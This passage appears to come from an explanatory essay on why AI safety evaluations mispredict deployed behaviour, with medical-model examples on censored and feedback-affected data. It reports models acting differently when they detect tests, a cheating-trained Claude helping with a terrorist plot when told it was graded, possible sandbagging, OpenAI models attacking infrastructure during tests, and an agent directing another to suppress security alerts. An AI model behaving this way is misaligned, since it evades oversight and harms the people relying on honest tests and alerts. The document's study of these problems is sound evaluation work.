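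Infobae reports that the researchers compared a test called "Respecting warnings" with de-identified records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the agent had faced a similar decision. Results in the two settings differed by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of production cases.

The model's success seemed to depend more on what it thought the test was about than on whether it noticed the test. It succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a document or web page. The overall success rate was 46.1%. The difference makes sense, because an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for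 a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

Those percentages alone don't establish the cause, because the warnings that models misread may have been the harder ones. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what the agent was told. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised success substantially, and giving it a wrong one lowered success substantially.

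The experiment is stronger evidence than the gap because it compares the same test under different instructions. The gap depends on how well the test and production cases match, and the researchers describe the matching as approximate. If the warnings in the test were more ambiguous than those in Codex, success would have been lower even for a model that did not notice it was being tested. Mistaken objectives may explain only part of the gap. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the correct objective, the overall success rate would have risen by 15.2 points, less than half of the largest gap. That calculation pools the models, so it is only a rough guide to any one of them.

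The test got the models' rates badly wrong, but it was some help in ranking them. According to OpenAI, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from only six models.

### Making tests more like real use

Evaluation awareness affects models differently, so no fixed adjustment can correct for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experimental version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and making the grader visible. Another model might do badly on purpose, for example by hiding a dangerous skill so that its developer will release the model.

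Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as an unsolved measurement problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than it can detect. It therefore wants some evidence, such as monitoring during deployment, that does not depend on realistic tests.

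Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic chose the main case studies in one set of audits from transcripts without such remarks, but its researchers considered this far from sufficient. They also ask whether a situation like the one tested could plausibly arise in real use. If it could not, the finding is weak evidence about deployment, even if the model behaved naturally.

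OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent results from simulated tools can reveal that even a replay of real work is a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A team that has checked its tests against production for one model should repeat the check for the next.

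Some gaps arise simply because the test left out part of the deployed system. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems during cybersecurity tests. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's later analysis, the models' tendency to do this fell more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The test environment had neither, so the result was a poor estimate of the models' behavior in ChatGPT, but it indicated what they could do wherever those protections were missing.

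### Failures that safeguards hide

Production data can also mislead, for classifiers as much as for language models, because a safeguard that stops a failure removes it from the failure count. Statisticians call data censored when something prevents anyone from observing the outcome.

Suppose an agent tries to delete files it should keep in 40 of 10,000 tasks, and a filter blocks 38 of the attempts. The company's test, run without the filter, correctly predicted 40 deletions for the model alone. The company sees only two in production, so the test appears to exaggerate the danger twentyfold, although the filter accounts for the whole difference. If managers remove the filter because deletions are so rare, they will get about 40 deletions over the same number of tasks.

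The team should count harmful attempts in both the test and production. Someone should also review the blocked actions, because a filter may stop legitimate ones. If the reviewer can't decide about ten of the 38 blocked actions, the number of harmful attempts lies between 30 and 40. Even this count is incomplete, because an agent stopped at the third step of a task never reaches the tenth, where it might have emailed a customer's data to a stranger. Engineers can replay the blocked tasks in a simulated environment with the filter off to see what the agent would have done next.

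People hide failures in the same way. Suppose model A misses 30 cases of pneumonia a week, and radiologists catch 27 of them before the patients go home. At most three can become incidents. If radiologists are short-staffed and catch only 18, twelve patients go home untreated, and incidents could quadruple with no change in the model. The hospital should therefore store the model's answer before a radiologist sees the case, and compare it with the eventual diagnosis.

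Sometimes a safeguard prevents anyone from learning whether the model was right. When a shop's fraud filter cancels an order, nobody learns whether the customer would have paid. The shop could estimate how often the filter is wrong by letting through a small random share of the cheaper cancelled orders. If it releases 50 of 1,000 such orders and 15 turn out to be legitimate, then roughly 300 of the 1,000 were probably legitimate, with a 95% range of about 180 to 450. A hospital can't withhold a safeguard as freely, because doing so could harm patients.

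Agents can also interfere with monitoring. IT-Online describes a case from 3 October 2026 in which an OpenAI coding agent was instructed not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include automated security alerts and directed another agent to suppress notifications to the security team. A company that relies on such alerts could send a test alert every day. If the test alert doesn't arrive, the absence of other alerts is not evidence that the agents are behaving well.

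### Predictions that change the answers

A prediction can also change the outcome that the team later uses to judge it. Model A is partly protected because its output does not change whether a patient has pneumonia. The problem is worse for models that predict future events.

Model C, another invented example, warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate within a day. It flags 100 of 1,000 patients. The table compares outcomes if nobody sees the warnings with outcomes if staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 40 deteriorations.

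| | Nobody sees the warnings | Staff act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Warnings that appear correct | 60% | 20% |
| Deteriorations that the model flagged | 75% | 50% |

The warnings halved the number of deteriorations, from 80 to 40, but the model looks much worse by both of the usual measures. More effective treatment makes the model seem to raise more false alarms. A monitoring team that saw only the right-hand column might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

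Retraining on these records could harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like the flagged ones have a 20% risk. If it warns staff only when the risk exceeds 30%, it will stop flagging them, staff will stop treating them early, and the 40 deteriorations that early treatment had been preventing will occur.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose radiologists see model A's answer before they write their reports, and the hospital uses the reports as the correct labels. If the radiologists accept 160 of the model's 560 wrong readings each week, the measured error rate falls from 5.6% to 4.0%.

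There are several remedies, all with drawbacks.

- **Run the model silently before release.** It makes predictions that no one sees, so they can't affect treatment. For model C this would produce the left-hand column. The results gradually go out of date, and once the model has proved useful it is hard to justify hiding its warnings.
- **Withhold a few warnings at random.** This keeps the estimate current, but is acceptable only where the risk is low and an ethics committee agrees. Small numbers also give vague answers. If six of ten unwarned patients deteriorate, the 95% range for the true share is about 26–88%.
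- **Use an outcome that the response can't change.** For model C, this might be a blood test taken when the warning appears and before any treatment. For model A, a second radiologist could read a sample of images without seeing the model's answer.
- **Record what staff did, and adjust for it.** Statistical methods can estimate what would have happened without treatment, but only if the records contain the reasons why some patients got it and others did not. Nurses often act on things they never write down.
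- **Measure the benefit of the whole system.** The hospital could introduce model C in randomly chosen wards first and compare deteriorations between wards. This would show whether patients do better, which is what matters most, but it would not separate the model's accuracy from the quality of the treatment.

For model C, the hospital should probably start with silent running and then introduce the model ward by ward. Neither step requires taking warnings away from staff who already have them.

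### Comparing the forecast with what happened

The team should write down its forecast before release, because it may later remember the forecast as vaguer and more accurate than it was. The record should include the expected rate and its range, the traffic assumed, the safeguards active during the test, and the grader version. Someone outside the team should keep a copy.

After release, the grader used in the tests also has to judge the production cases, as in deployment simulation. If the hospital based its forecast on diagnoses confirmed after four weeks, it can't fairly compare that forecast with the corrections that radiologists made on the first day. A forecast can be accurate for every known failure and still omit the most important one, so Williams and colleagues also searched real traffic for kinds of misbehaviour missing from their list. They found no new kinds for GPT-5.4, but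 they had set out to detect only kinds that occurred in at least about three of every 100,000 replies.

Misses are easiest to compare as factors, but a count of zero makes the factor infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this by calculating each rate as

(K + ½) / (N + 1),

where K is the number of failures and N the number of cases. If a test finds no failures in 1,000 cases and production has five in 10,000, the adjusted rates are 0.050% and 0.055%, a factor of only 1.1. The test was too small to predict a lower rate than that, so the close agreement is not much of an achievement.

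Suppose the hospital releases version 3.3 with its forecast of 4.8%, and this time there is no outbreak, but a busy month raises the portable share to 10%. After four weeks and 40,000 images, the error rate is 5.4%. The team first puts the real share into the forecast:

0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 4.5% = 5.25%.

The change in traffic accounts for 0.45 of the 0.6 points. The forecast came from 2,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the remaining 0.15 points could easily be chance.

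If two points had remained unexplained, the team would have had to look for a cause. It could have run the stored test images through the production software to see whether the answers changed, regraded a sample of the original test cases, and checked whether one slice of the data accounted for most of the extra errors. With a language model, a team could also compare the model's reasoning in testing and production for signs of evaluation awareness.

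It's easy to invent a plausible explanation for a missed forecast afterward, so the team should test each one, as OpenAI did when its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. If the hospital blames a change in image software, errors should fall when the team restores the old software on a copy of the system. If no explanation passes its test, the team should make the next forecast's range at least as wide as the miss.
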